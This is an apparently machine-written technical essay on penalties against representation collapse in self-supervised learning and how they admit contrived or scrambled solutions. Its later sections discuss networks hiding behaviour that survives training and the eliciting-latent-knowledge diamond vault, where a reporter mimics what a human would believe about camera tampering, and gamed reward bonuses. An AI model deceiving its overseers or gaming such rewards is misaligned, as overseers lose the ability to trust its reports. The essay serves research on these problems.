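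Engineers have often prevented collapse indirectly, for example by blocking the gradient through one of the two branches or by using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) criticises many of these safeguards as "under-specified", meaning that degenerate embeddings can satisfy them. Explicit penalties can also accept degenerate solutions.

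### The price of a constant output

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), a widely used method from 2021, adds two penalties to the matching loss. Lee uses them in a robot-control model in this form, for a batch Z of B embeddings:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε))

c(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The variance term v penalises every dimension whose standard deviation over the batch is below a target γ. The small constant ε keeps the gradient finite when the variance is zero. The covariance term c sums the squared covariances between different dimensions, so it penalises dimensions that duplicate one another.

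A constant encoder has zero variance in every dimension and zero covariance, and its prediction loss is zero. Its total is therefore

λ(γ − √ε)

where λ is the weight on the variance term. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this comes to 0.99λ. Suppose a useful solution meets the variance target and costs 5 elsewhere, in prediction error and covariance. It has a lower total than the constant encoder only if 0.99λ is greater than 5, so λ has to exceed about 5.05. Lee's model uses λ = 25, which raises the price of a constant output to 24.75.

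There are other solutions between these two. Suppose λ is 4 and the useful solution's loss of 5 is all squared prediction error. The constant solution's loss is 3.96. Shrinking the useful embeddings to 40 per cent of their size reduces the prediction error to 16 per cent, or 0.8, and adds a variance penalty of about 2.4. The total is about 3.2, lower than either of the others. A weak penalty may thus produce a shrunken representation instead of a constant one. The designer would see the variance term, before it is multiplied by λ, settle at about 0.6 instead of the 0.99 expected from full collapse.

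The variance term has no effect above the target. An embedding with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 1,000 both get a perfect score, so scaling up any accepted solution gives another accepted solution. For Lee's robot, a step counts as complete when the current embedding is close enough to the goal's embedding. A fixed threshold would become stricter or looser as the scale drifted, so Lee ties the threshold to a running estimate of the scale.

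It also helps to check whether a perfect score is possible. Lee trained with batches of 64 embeddings in 256 dimensions. After subtracting the batch average, 64 points can vary in at most 63 directions, so 256 dimensions can't all vary and all be uncorrelated. If every dimension meets its variance target, the covariance term can't fall below about 3.06. An engineer who expects both terms to reach zero could mistake this floor for a failure of training.

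### Matching a whole distribution

LeJEPA replaces VICReg's separate terms with a penalty on the full distribution of embeddings. This penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. At each step, it projects the batch onto many random directions and compares the distribution of values along each one with a bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that a distribution that matches the Gaussian along every direction matches it as a whole. Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that it minimises prediction error on later tasks when the designer doesn't know those tasks in advance.

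SIGReg rules out some of the solutions VICReg accepts. A standard Gaussian has a fixed scale and independent dimensions, so inflated embeddings no longer pass, nor do embeddings whose dimensions are uncorrelated but still dependent. But SIGReg still depends only on the marginal distribution of the embeddings, so the shuffling argument applies in full. An encoder could compute a hash of each photograph, use it to seed a random-number generator and output d Gaussian numbers. It would score as well as a genuine Gaussian sample.

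The matching loss would rule out that encoder, because two crops of one photograph have different hashes, but it would still allow a hash of something that all the crops share, such as a serial number printed all over the photograph. The combined objective therefore accepts scrambles of any feature that survives cropping and varies enough between photographs. Natural photographs seldom contain such an identifier, and the method works well on them. Balestriero and LeCun report that a linear classifier on a frozen encoder reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard test with 1,000 categories. They also found that the training loss correlated strongly with the classifier's accuracy, so a lower loss on this data usually meant more useful features.

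A penalty as computed during training can accept more solutions than its formula suggests. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) generated batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined them to fewer directions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. They counted a batch as accepted if its score fell within the range of 95 per cent of genuine Gaussian batches. SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 directions and 90 per cent of those confined to 32. The 48-direction batches scored better than all 1,000 genuine ones.

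The variance of the embeddings can differ between random directions for two reasons. The first is that the embeddings occupy only r of the d dimensions. Das and Chaudhari calculate the resulting variation as 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is about 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. The second is finite sampling, which produces variation of about 2/B in a batch of size B even when the distribution is truly Gaussian. For 256 embeddings this is 0.008, too close to 0.010 for the test to separate the two reliably. With 1,024 embeddings, the sampling noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejected the confined batches. The number of random directions doesn't appear in either expression, and using more of them did not help.

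Das and Chaudhari built these batches on purpose, so the result is about what SIGReg accepts. But they also measured encoders trained with LeJEPA and found that the effective number of dimensions stayed well below d throughout training.

A penalty that accepts fewer solutions can exclude ones the designer would want. Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian condition into three parts: the lengths of the embeddings, their directions, and independence between length and direction. Enforcing all three gave 79.98 per cent accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet, against 78.92 per cent for SIGReg. Dropping the independence requirement, which lets in more solutions, raised accuracy to 81.00 per cent. They argue that the best encoders give ambiguous images shorter embeddings, so length and direction should be related, which the independence requirement rules out.

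### Where the variance comes from

Even a penalty that works perfectly leaves open what the variation is about. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* makes this precise with the law of total variance. Suppose a model has to predict the embedding z of a hidden word from the visible words around it, the context. The covariance of z is always the sum of two parts:

Cov(z) = E[Cov(z | context)] + Cov(E[z | context])

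The first part on the right is noise, the variation in z that remains once the context is known. The second is signal, the variation that the context accounts for. SIGReg fixes their sum but not how it is split between them. In one dimension, with a total variance of 1, a split of 0.9 signal and 0.1 noise gets the same score as a split of 0.01 and 0.99. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* proves that if z consists of a tiny signal plus Gaussian noise unrelated to the context, both the penalty and the mutual information between z and the context go to zero as the signal shrinks to nothing. A hash of the hidden word would serve as well as randomly generated noise if the context gives no clue to it.

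The paper concludes that preventing collapse is necessary but not sufficient. It predicts that a text model trained with SIGReg would keep a healthy effective rank but still perform far worse than a conventional language model. Nobody has yet reported that experiment.

The main loss does affect the split between signal and noise. For the best possible predictor, the squared prediction error equals the noise part. If the penalty holds the sum of the two parts constant, reducing the error means turning noise into signal. Training on the full objective therefore favours features that are easy to predict. Whether those are the features the designer wanted depends on the data. In video, the most predictable features often describe the scenery.

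### When the background satisfies the penalty

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, used a very simple world to demonstrate the problem. Each video showed a single dot moving around a square for 17 frames, and the model received the dot's displacement at each step as an action. They added background noise that either changed every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. After training the model on a million videos, they tested whether a linear layer could recover the dot's position from the embeddings.

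With no background noise, all the methods tested did well. JEPA models trained with VICReg also did well when the noise changed at every frame, but they failed when the noise was fixed, even with settings tuned for each type and level of noise. A model that instead learned to reconstruct the pixels still worked at all but the highest noise levels.

They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the encoder copies values from the background and ignores the dot. The background is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that repeats its input makes no error. The background differs between videos, so the variance over a batch is high enough. Its pixels are independent of each other, so their covariance is zero on average. Every term of the objective is then zero. The table extends the calculation to other encoders.

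| What the embedding contains | Prediction loss, fixed background | Prediction loss, changing background | Variance and covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same values for every frame | 0 | 0 | 0.99λ |
| A hash of the whole frame | High | High | About 0 |
| A copy or a hash of the background | 0 | High | About 0 |
| The dot's position, in several uncorrelated forms | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

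The entries for the hash of the whole frame assume that the predictor can't infer the next hash from the current one. Only the intended encoder does well on every criterion when the background changes. If the background is fixed, the copy and a hash-like scramble of the background also do well on every criterion.

The table also shows that the intended encoder ties with the copy, because the dot moves exactly as the action specifies and its position is therefore predictable too. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the 2022 calculation proves that a background-copying encoder reaches zero loss, but not that the objective favours it. It adds that the calculation covers only Gaussian noise and assumes a predictor that repeats its input. *H-JEPA* proves stronger versions that address all three points, and uses them to justify an extra term that requires the model to infer the action from successive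 embeddings. The model can't do this if the embeddings describe only the background. Sobal and colleagues had found that this kind of training worked well with a single dot, but it captured only what the actions controlled and missed other moving dots.

According to *Predictive Closure* (2026), whether the encoder keeps a feature depends on how much uncertainty the feature adds to the prediction. A fixed background adds none, but one that changes at every frame adds all of its entropy, so the encoder drops it and keeps the dot. This account also explains why Karmann and colleagues' model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball. However, the unpredictable features can be the useful ones. In an experiment by Pendharkar, a visual cue that changed at random determined which action earned a reward, and the embedding barely recorded it. The training objective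 didn't include the reward, so the cue's usefulness had no effect on the loss.

Recent models have the same weakness with more realistic images. LeWorldModel (2026) learns to plan from video and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of its four test environments with a wood texture and found that planning success dropped substantially. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) gives a likely reason. Complex backgrounds vary widely between observations, so the encoder can satisfy SIGReg mainly by recording the scene's appearance, which leaves less pressure to record what moves. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) raises a similar concern about VICReg's variance threshold. Its model is supposed to discard irrelevant background features, but training may keep them because they help to reach the threshold.

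Penalising all slow features could discard content the task needs. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) found that a penalty on low variance can also lose content that rarely changes, such as a cube that stays still until the robot touches it. Its remedy reserves part of the embedding for slowly changing content. For most of a video, though, the cube looks as static as a wood-grain table, and no statistic of the embeddings' spread shows that only the cube matters to the task.

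### A penalty met partly by scale

With some penalties, a network can always improve its score. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, study which parts of a language model's internal representation stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. In a side experiment, they trained a small encoder on 300 pairs of paraphrases, using representations from seven language models. The loss was the squared distance between paraphrases minus a weighted log-determinant of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances along the matrix's principal directions. It falls towards minus infinity if any of these variances shrinks to zero, so subtracting it from the loss discourages collapse.

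It also rewards larger outputs. Multiplying all 64 outputs by a factor s adds 128 ln s to the log-determinant, which can grow without limit. Only the distance between paraphrases counteracts this, and that distance is zero at any scale if the encoder gives both members of every pair the same embedding.

The results for GPT-2 suggest that this happened to a considerable extent:

| Loss | Effective rank (out of 64) | Variance of the features | Squared distance between paraphrases |
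|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between paraphrases only | 16.0 | 0.006 | 0.0000 |
| With the log-determinant term | 58.5 | 4,991 | 0.0149 |

The variance rose by a factor of about 830,000. Over 64 dimensions, that increase alone adds about 64 × ln 830,000, or 872, to the log-determinant. The encoder therefore satisfied the term partly by inflating its outputs. The other six models show the same pattern, with variances between 3,686 and 8,418. Grant and Wang discuss the rank but not the scale.

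Inflation doesn't explain the improvement in rank, though, because effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, which stay the same when every output is multiplied by the same number. The term did spread the embeddings over more directions, as Grant and Wang say, but it also enlarged them. The two figures for rank aren't enough to work out how much of the log-determinant's rise came from the more even spread.

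These measurements also don't show that the embeddings mean anything. Suppose the encoder had memorised the 300 pairs and given each one its own random list of 64 numbers. The distance between paraphrases would be zero. The effective rank, under the usual entropy-based definition, would be about 57, because 300 random points never spread perfectly evenly over 64 dimensions. The seven trained encoders had ranks between 57.0 and 59.5, so memorisation can't be ruled out without a test on new paraphrases.

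### Writing down an accepted set

For a new penalty, a designer can proceed as follows.

1. Find the best possible score and check that a network can reach it. A log-determinant has no best score, and VICReg's two terms can't both reach zero when the batch is smaller than the embedding.
2. Write down exactly which numbers the penalty uses, from which layer and over which batch. Then list the changes to the outputs that leave those numbers alone: shuffling them among inputs, renaming, rotating, rescaling, or any invertible rewriting.
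3. Apply each of these changes to the intended solution. Add some standard bad candidates, including a constant output, a hash of the input, and a copy or hash of anything irrelevant that the training views share.
4. Calculate the main loss and the penalty for every candidate, at the penalty weight planned for training. Cross out those whose total is clearly higher than that of the intended solution. Look for compromises too, such as a shrunken version of the intended solution.
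5. Run the actual penalty code on artificial batches with known defects, at the planned batch size, as Das and Chaudhari did. Any defective batch that passes belongs on the list.
6. For each candidate that remains, name the property that separates it from the intended solution. If no term in the objective depends on that property, then the data, the architecture or the course of training has to supply it.

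## Judging whether training will find the contrived solution

A contrived solution does harm only if training reaches it. Gradient descent starts from random weights and moves in small steps, so it reaches some solutions that satisfy the objective easily and others almost never.

### The case for worry

Meaningless solutions far outnumber meaningful ones. There are 6,435 ways to split 16 photographs into two equal groups, and only one separates the cats from the dogs. If training picked an accepted solution at random, it would almost certainly pick a meaningless one.

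Networks can also learn meaningless solutions. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues found that image classifiers could memorise labels assigned at random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls this result striking because such networks still generalise well when the labels are real. Neither the architecture nor gradient descent prevents a network from learning an arbitrary mapping if doing so lowers the loss.

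A network might not have to learn its scramble, because its random initial weights already give different photographs different outputs for no meaningful reason. In the cat-and-dog example, the network supplies its own labels, so the first labels come from random weights, and training then teaches the network to predict them. Gradient descent also can't go directly to a simple solution, such as the constant wire for the dog classifier, and it may reach a contrived one first and stay there.

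### What the count leaves out

Training adjusts the parameters of a fixed network, and some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others. Counting functions is therefore a poor guide to what training will find. Critics have raised the same objection to counting arguments about whether AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers.

Pakman and colleagues measured how much the difference matters in small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings classify every training image correctly, and how well a typical one of these settings classifies 10,000 new images. Any labelling of the new images is compatible with a perfect training score, and a labelling chosen at random would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for their basic network on handwritten digits.

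| Training images | Random labelling | Typical weight setting that fits the training images | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 10% | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 10% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance at 600 images, and gradient descent adds the rest. In most of the cases Pakman and colleagues tried, the advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew. Their networks were small, with at most about 152,000 weights.

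The usual explanation is simplicity bias, networks' tendency to represent and learn simple functions. Pakman and colleagues summarise two findings. Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that most weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that a function's probability under random weights falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

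An exponential fall in each function's probability doesn't settle whether training will find a simple one, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. If one extra bit of description halves each function's probability but doubles the number of functions, the two effects cancel. The measured accuracies are more informative because they include both effects, and they are far above chance.

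However, these experiments used correct labels for the training images, whereas a penalty on label balance provides no labels. The results therefore suggest that networks favour regular functions over irregular ones, but not that they favour the regular function the designer wants.

### How hash-like an untrained network is

A single random neuron usually responds the same way to two nearly identical inputs, unlike a hash function. If its weights are Gaussian and its threshold is zero, the probability that it fires for only one of two inputs is θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. For two video frames with a cosine similarity of 0.99, this probability is 4.5 per cent, whereas one bit of a good hash would differ between the frames with a probability of 50 per cent.

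Depth can change this, because some networks amplify small differences from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues found that moving networks towards this "chaotic" regime weakened their simplicity bias and harmed generalisation. The size of an untrained network's initial weights therefore partly determines whether it resembles a hash.

Sun and colleagues measured untrained encoders in two robot-control models, LeWorldModel and INTACT. The average cosine similarity between representations of different inputs was 0.999, and differences between inputs made up only about 0.01 per cent of the representation's average squared size. These encoders started much closer to collapse than to a hash. A random neuron with a zero threshold would respond the same way to about 98.6 per cent of pairs with that similarity.

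The tiny differences still spread over many directions, with an effective rank of 33.2 in LeWorldModel and 21.5 in INTACT. A later layer that subtracts the average and enlarges what remains could turn these differences into a varied signal. An untrained network's outputs may therefore count as collapsed under a penalty on the raw values but not under one on the normalised values.

### Whether training keeps its initial randomness

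The worry about random weights also assumes that training at least partly preserves them. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by training image classifiers from initial weights at scales from 0.1 to 2.5 and comparing their final accuracies. A large spread in accuracy means that the trained network still depends on how it started.

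| Training method, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, with an L2 penalty | 0.3 |

Adam is a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and an L2 penalty is a form of weight decay. With plain gradient descent, every network exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training data, so the difference would not have been visible in the training log. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the spread almost unchanged.

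Das and colleagues explain this with two running totals. For a batch size b, learning rate ηₖ at step k, and weight-decay coefficient μ, they are

(1/b) Σ ηₖ² and μ Σ ηₖ

The first total tracks the effect of noisy, finite steps, and the second tracks weight decay. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the first total but leaves the second unchanged. A long training run with a low learning rate can therefore cause less forgetting than a short run with a high one.

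The experiment measured memory of the weights' scale, using labelled data, and didn't test whether a particular random scramble survives under a penalty. Still, it suggests that designers should take that possibility more seriously if they use plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and little weight decay.

### Hard to learn, but easy to replace

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studied how hard parity is to learn by training networks to compute the parity of a hidden half of their input bits. With 20 bits there are 184,756 possible halves, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. Longer parities were harder to learn. Multilayer perceptrons, the simplest layered networks, improved steadily with more data. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, handled noisy labels better but did poorly on long parities.

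The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. Still, it gives little reason to expect either architecture to learn the parity of thousands of pixels. A flat loss curve is weaker evidence that a network won't learn parity, because in a 2022 study that Paren cites, networks made gradual progress that did not show in the loss, and then improved abruptly.

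These results concern one particular parity, which the experimenter chooses and the network has to match. Any scramble will usually satisfy a penalty, so the network can use the easiest one. For example, the exclusive-or disguise for a constant gate needs only a bit that varies between photographs. A random feature can supply that bit, and undoing the disguise takes the parity of two internal values, which small networks learn readily. The difficulty of learning parity therefore makes the pixel-sum rule unlikely, but it doesn't rule out easier tricks.

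Simplicity bias can even favour a degenerate solution. Suppose the network sorts the cat and dog photographs by whether they are brighter than the median. The two groups are equal in size, similar photographs usually stay together, and the rule is far simpler than recognising animals. Paren describes earlier work by Shah and colleagues in which networks relied solely on the simplest feature and in some cases generalised worse as a result. A designer should look for simple, irrelevant features on the list before worrying about elaborate hashes.

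### What holds contrived machinery in place

In a comment on *Training Trace Priors*, one reader suggested weight decay as a simpler defence against hidden behaviour, since it would shrink any weights that don't help reduce the loss. Jermyn liked the idea but thought a network could get around it by involving every weight somehow. For example, the network could check whether it has left training in a different place for each input.

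The commenter replied that weight decay would also penalise the weights that choose the place and, more importantly, asked what optimisation pressure would build many copies of the check and randomise their use. The only answer the commenter could think of was a network that deliberately manipulates its own training, and the commenter doubted that this was possible.

Jermyn answered with the example of the interpreter, whose loops move the check around as a side effect. Since the interpreter helps with the task, the main loss favours keeping its weights. This answers the objection in principle, but neither of them had evidence that networks learn such interpreters.

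The commenter's question is worth asking about every candidate solution. Weights that lower neither the main loss nor the penalty will decay. But a disguise for a constant gate does lower the penalty, so ordinary weight decay is unlikely to remove it. Suppose the disguise removes a penalty of λ and needs ten extra weights of size 1. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001, those weights add 0.001 to the loss, so the disguise lowers the total loss whenever λ exceeds 0.001.

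### Starting from the correct solution

A designer can partly test this by starting a network at the intended solution and continuing to train it. If the objective is sound, the network should stay there or improve. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proposes this as a general way to compare objectives, because scoring every possible solution is usually impractical.

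Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, applied the test to networks that predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. One language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and others have nested brackets or simple English sentences. For each language, they started from a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones. They built some of these networks by hand and took others from earlier searches.

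They compared four objectives. The first had no regulariser, although they capped the network's complexity to keep the search manageable. Two others used standard penalties, L1 on the absolute size of the weights and L2 on their squares. The fourth used minimum description length (MDL), which minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data using its predictions. MDL treats 0.1 as a simple weight because it equals 1/10, but 0.02234 as a complicated one because it equals 1,117/50,000. L1 and L2 penalise the second number less because it is smaller. A network could therefore satisfy them while hiding memorised data in the digits of small weights.

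MDL has no usable gradient, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those with better scores. In one experiment, the algorithm could change only the weights and biases. The table shows how far the final test loss was above the best possible value on the three hardest languages.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
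| Two kinds of nested brackets | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Addition formulas | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Simple English sentences | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

On the other three languages, every objective stayed within 1.3 per cent. MDL did best overall, but when the algorithm could also change the architecture, MDL cut the description of the English network from 870 bits to 414 while the test loss rose by 2 per cent. The smaller network also gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur.

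They then repeated the test with gradient descent on three languages, without MDL. They used Adam for 1,000 passes through the data, with λ set to 1.

| Language | At the start | No regulariser | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| a's, then as many b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| One kind of nested brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

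Both penalties did more damage than having no regulariser. Abudy and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting. That explanation fits the genetic searches, where the training loss usually fell below that of the correct solution. It fits the gradient-descent runs less well. In five of the six runs with a penalty, the training loss ended higher than it started, so the penalty had worsened the network's fit to the training data as well as moving it away from the correct solution.

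Some movement is inevitable with L2. Suppose that, near the correct value w*, the main loss for a single weight is approximately (a/2)(w − w*)². Adding λw² moves the minimum to

w = a w* / (a + 2λ)

With a = 10, the weight shrinks to 83 per cent of its correct value when λ = 1, but only to 99.8 per cent when λ = 0.01. The gradient-descent test used only one λ and one random seed, so it doesn't show that L1 and L2 would do as much harm at smaller values of λ.

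Anyone designing a penalty can run a version of this test:

1. Build the intended solution by hand, or train the same architecture to produce it using labels. A modest set of labelled photographs would be enough for cats and dogs.
2. Record the main loss, the penalty and a direct measure of the wanted property, such as how often the groups match the species.
3. Remove the labels and continue training on the full objective. Try the planned λ, some smaller values and zero, with several seeds each.
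4. Repeat the test from a contrived solution, such as a network trained to reproduce a fixed random split.

One test is to start training from the intended solution. If the total loss falls while the desired property disappears, the objective favours something other than the intended solution. A sudden jump in the loss at the start may only mean that the learning rate is too high. If the network stays at the intended solution, that solution is stable, but training from random weights might still not reach it. If the network also stays at the contrived solution when started there, the outcome depends on where training starts.

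### Changing the strength of a penalty

In *LDReg*, Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024) give an example of a penalty overpowering a safeguard. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method that brings two views of the same photograph together and pushes different photographs apart. Pushing them apart is supposed to prevent collapse.

Their regulariser changes local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out. They estimate it as m/(w − m), where w is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and m is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. Normally they raise the dimensionality to improve the representation, but in one experiment they lowered it with a penalty of β times the average logarithm of the local intrinsic dimensionality.

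| Penalty weight β | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Effective rank | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 470.2 | 18.8 |
| 0.01 | 64.2% | 150.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 63.1% | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | Complete collapse | – | – |

The contrastive loss didn't prevent collapse because collapse can raise it by at most a fixed amount, which a large enough penalty can outweigh. If every embedding is identical, the contrastive loss equals ln 4,095, or about 8.3, for a batch of 2,048 photographs with two views each. Reducing the local dimension from 18.8 to 1 lowers the penalty by 2.9β. At β = 10 this reduction is 29, much more than the contrastive loss at collapse.

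Huang and colleagues deliberately asked for something close to collapse, so the SADL experiments are more relevant to a designer who wants variety. Sun and colleagues tried several terms that act directly on INTACT's encoder, including the MCR² expansion term, which rewards variety using a log-determinant, and VCReg, which uses variance and covariance penalties like VICReg's. Their own method, SADL, adds pressure only while the encoder provides less variety than the final output requires. The table shows how often the robot completed its tasks after one pass through the data, with three training runs at each weight.

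| Term on the encoder | Weight | Average success | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCR² expansion | 0.1 | 64.7% | 13.3% |
| MCR² expansion | 0.3 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| MCR² expansion | 10 | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| VCReg | 0.01 | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| VCReg | 1 | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| SADL | 0.01 | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| SADL | 1 | 93.3% | 91.2% |

With MCR² at a weight of 0.1, one run did worse than the untrained model, which succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time on average. The other two runs averaged about 90 per cent. A designer who tried only one seed could have concluded either that the term worked or that it was useless. VCReg was much more consistent, so not every term applied to the encoder is this unstable.

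The failures at high weights are closest to the hash-like case, because the representations varied as required but were of little use for control. Sun and colleagues call a run "over-regularized" if at least half of the representation's energy comes from differences between inputs but the robot succeeds less than 30 per cent of the time. By the end of training, five of the 24 MCR² runs met this description and none had collapsed. The success rates don't show whether the encoders had scrambled their inputs, encoded irrelevant scenery or done something else.

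### Conditions that make the contrived solution likely

The first warning sign is a large penalty weight early in training, when the main loss may not yet provide a consistent direction and the network can satisfy the penalty before it learns the task. Designers can check for this by comparing the sizes of the two terms' gradients on the same batches during the first few hundred steps. Huang et al. and Sun et al. show that a large weight can be harmful, but they kept the weights fixed throughout training, so the claim that timing matters depends mainly on the argument about the dog classifier.

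The risk is also higher if random weights nearly satisfy the penalty. The commenter on Jermyn's post described an untrained network as badly violating the 50/50 rule, but entropy changes little near 50/50. A neuron that fires 40 per cent of the time already has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the maximum is 1. Calculating the penalty for ten untrained networks takes a few minutes. If their scores are close to the best possible, a good score after training is no evidence that the network has learned anything, and the penalty does little to move the weights away from their random starting values.

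The most serious case is an intended solution that itself incurs a penalty. The contrived solution then has the lower total whenever

λ > (L_contrived − L_intended) / (R_intended − R_contrived)

where L is the main loss and R is the penalty. Suppose nine in ten of the animals are cats, so correct sorting has a penalty of 0.53 and a balanced scramble has almost none. If the scramble's main loss is 0.5 higher, it has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.94. Training might still fail to find it, but from that point on a better optimiser makes the problem worse.

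## Rewarding informative answers when the truth cannot be checked

A designer can check whether a network sorts cats from dogs by labelling a few hundred photographs and counting the errors. Some reward bonuses have to work where nobody can supply such labels. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for AI systems that know more than their overseers about what is happening.

### The guarded diamond

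*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and a camera films the room. A network called the predictor takes recent footage and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, may look as good as one that stops a thief. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, even though the footage doesn't show it.

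The designer therefore trains a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training answers can come only from scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two different reporters would get all of these right. The honest reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, while the human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when tampering fools the viewer, and the training set has no such scenes, so their training losses are identical. If the labellers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies them.

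A regulariser might break the tie. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

### Rewarding answers that vary

Two worlds can produce identical footage even if the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but the honest reporter doesn't. This suggests a bonus for reporters whose answers vary more. The designer could measure this variation by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

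A reporter can earn this bonus without being honest by using the predictor's state as a "random seed", the number that starts a random-number generator. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if that world were real. In the training scenes people are sure what happened, so every candidate world gives the right answer and the training loss doesn't rise. In the other scenes the answers vary with the predictor's state, like a hash of it, but give no information about the diamond.

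Suppose 100 scenes look safe, but 10 of them hide a theft. The table compares four reporters when the bonus equals the entropy of their answers.

| Reporter | Times it answers "stolen" | Bonus (bits) | Thefts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 10 | 0.47 | 10 | 0 |
| "Stolen" for 10 scrambled scenes | 10 | 0.47 | 1 on average | 9 on average |
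| Coin flip | About 50 | About 1 | 5 on average | 45 on average |

The bonus penalises the human simulator, as the designer intended. But flagging any 10 of the 100 scenes earns the same 0.47 bits, because entropy depends only on how many scenes receive each answer. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose those 10 scenes, and about a third of them include no thefts. The coin flip earns more than twice as much as the honest reporter.

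Changing the weight of the bonus doesn't help. None of the 100 scenes has a label, so the main loss can't distinguish the four reporters, and the coin flip ranks first at any positive weight. The designer could cap the bonus at 0.47 bits, but this requires knowing how common thefts are, and it only restores the tie between the honest reporter and the scramble. Basing the bonus on sensitivity instead of entropy may be worse. An honest answer about the diamond changes only when the diamond's fate does, whereas a scramble can change with any detail of the predictor's state, such as the voltage on a wire.

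A penalty on complexity doesn't reliably exclude the scramble either. The Alignment Research Center points out that if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, then simulating a person with a random seed is also much simpler and faster. The Center had published this counterexample before the contest, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

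### Rewarding usefulness to a second model

The scramble's answers are varied but useless, so an alternative is to reward useful answers. In the most common version, a second model sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. A truthful "stolen" should help, since a theft affects much of what the predictor represents. A scrambled "stolen" may depend on the same activations, but a second model with limited computing power probably can't work out the activations from it. Sixteen of the winning entries used some form of this idea.

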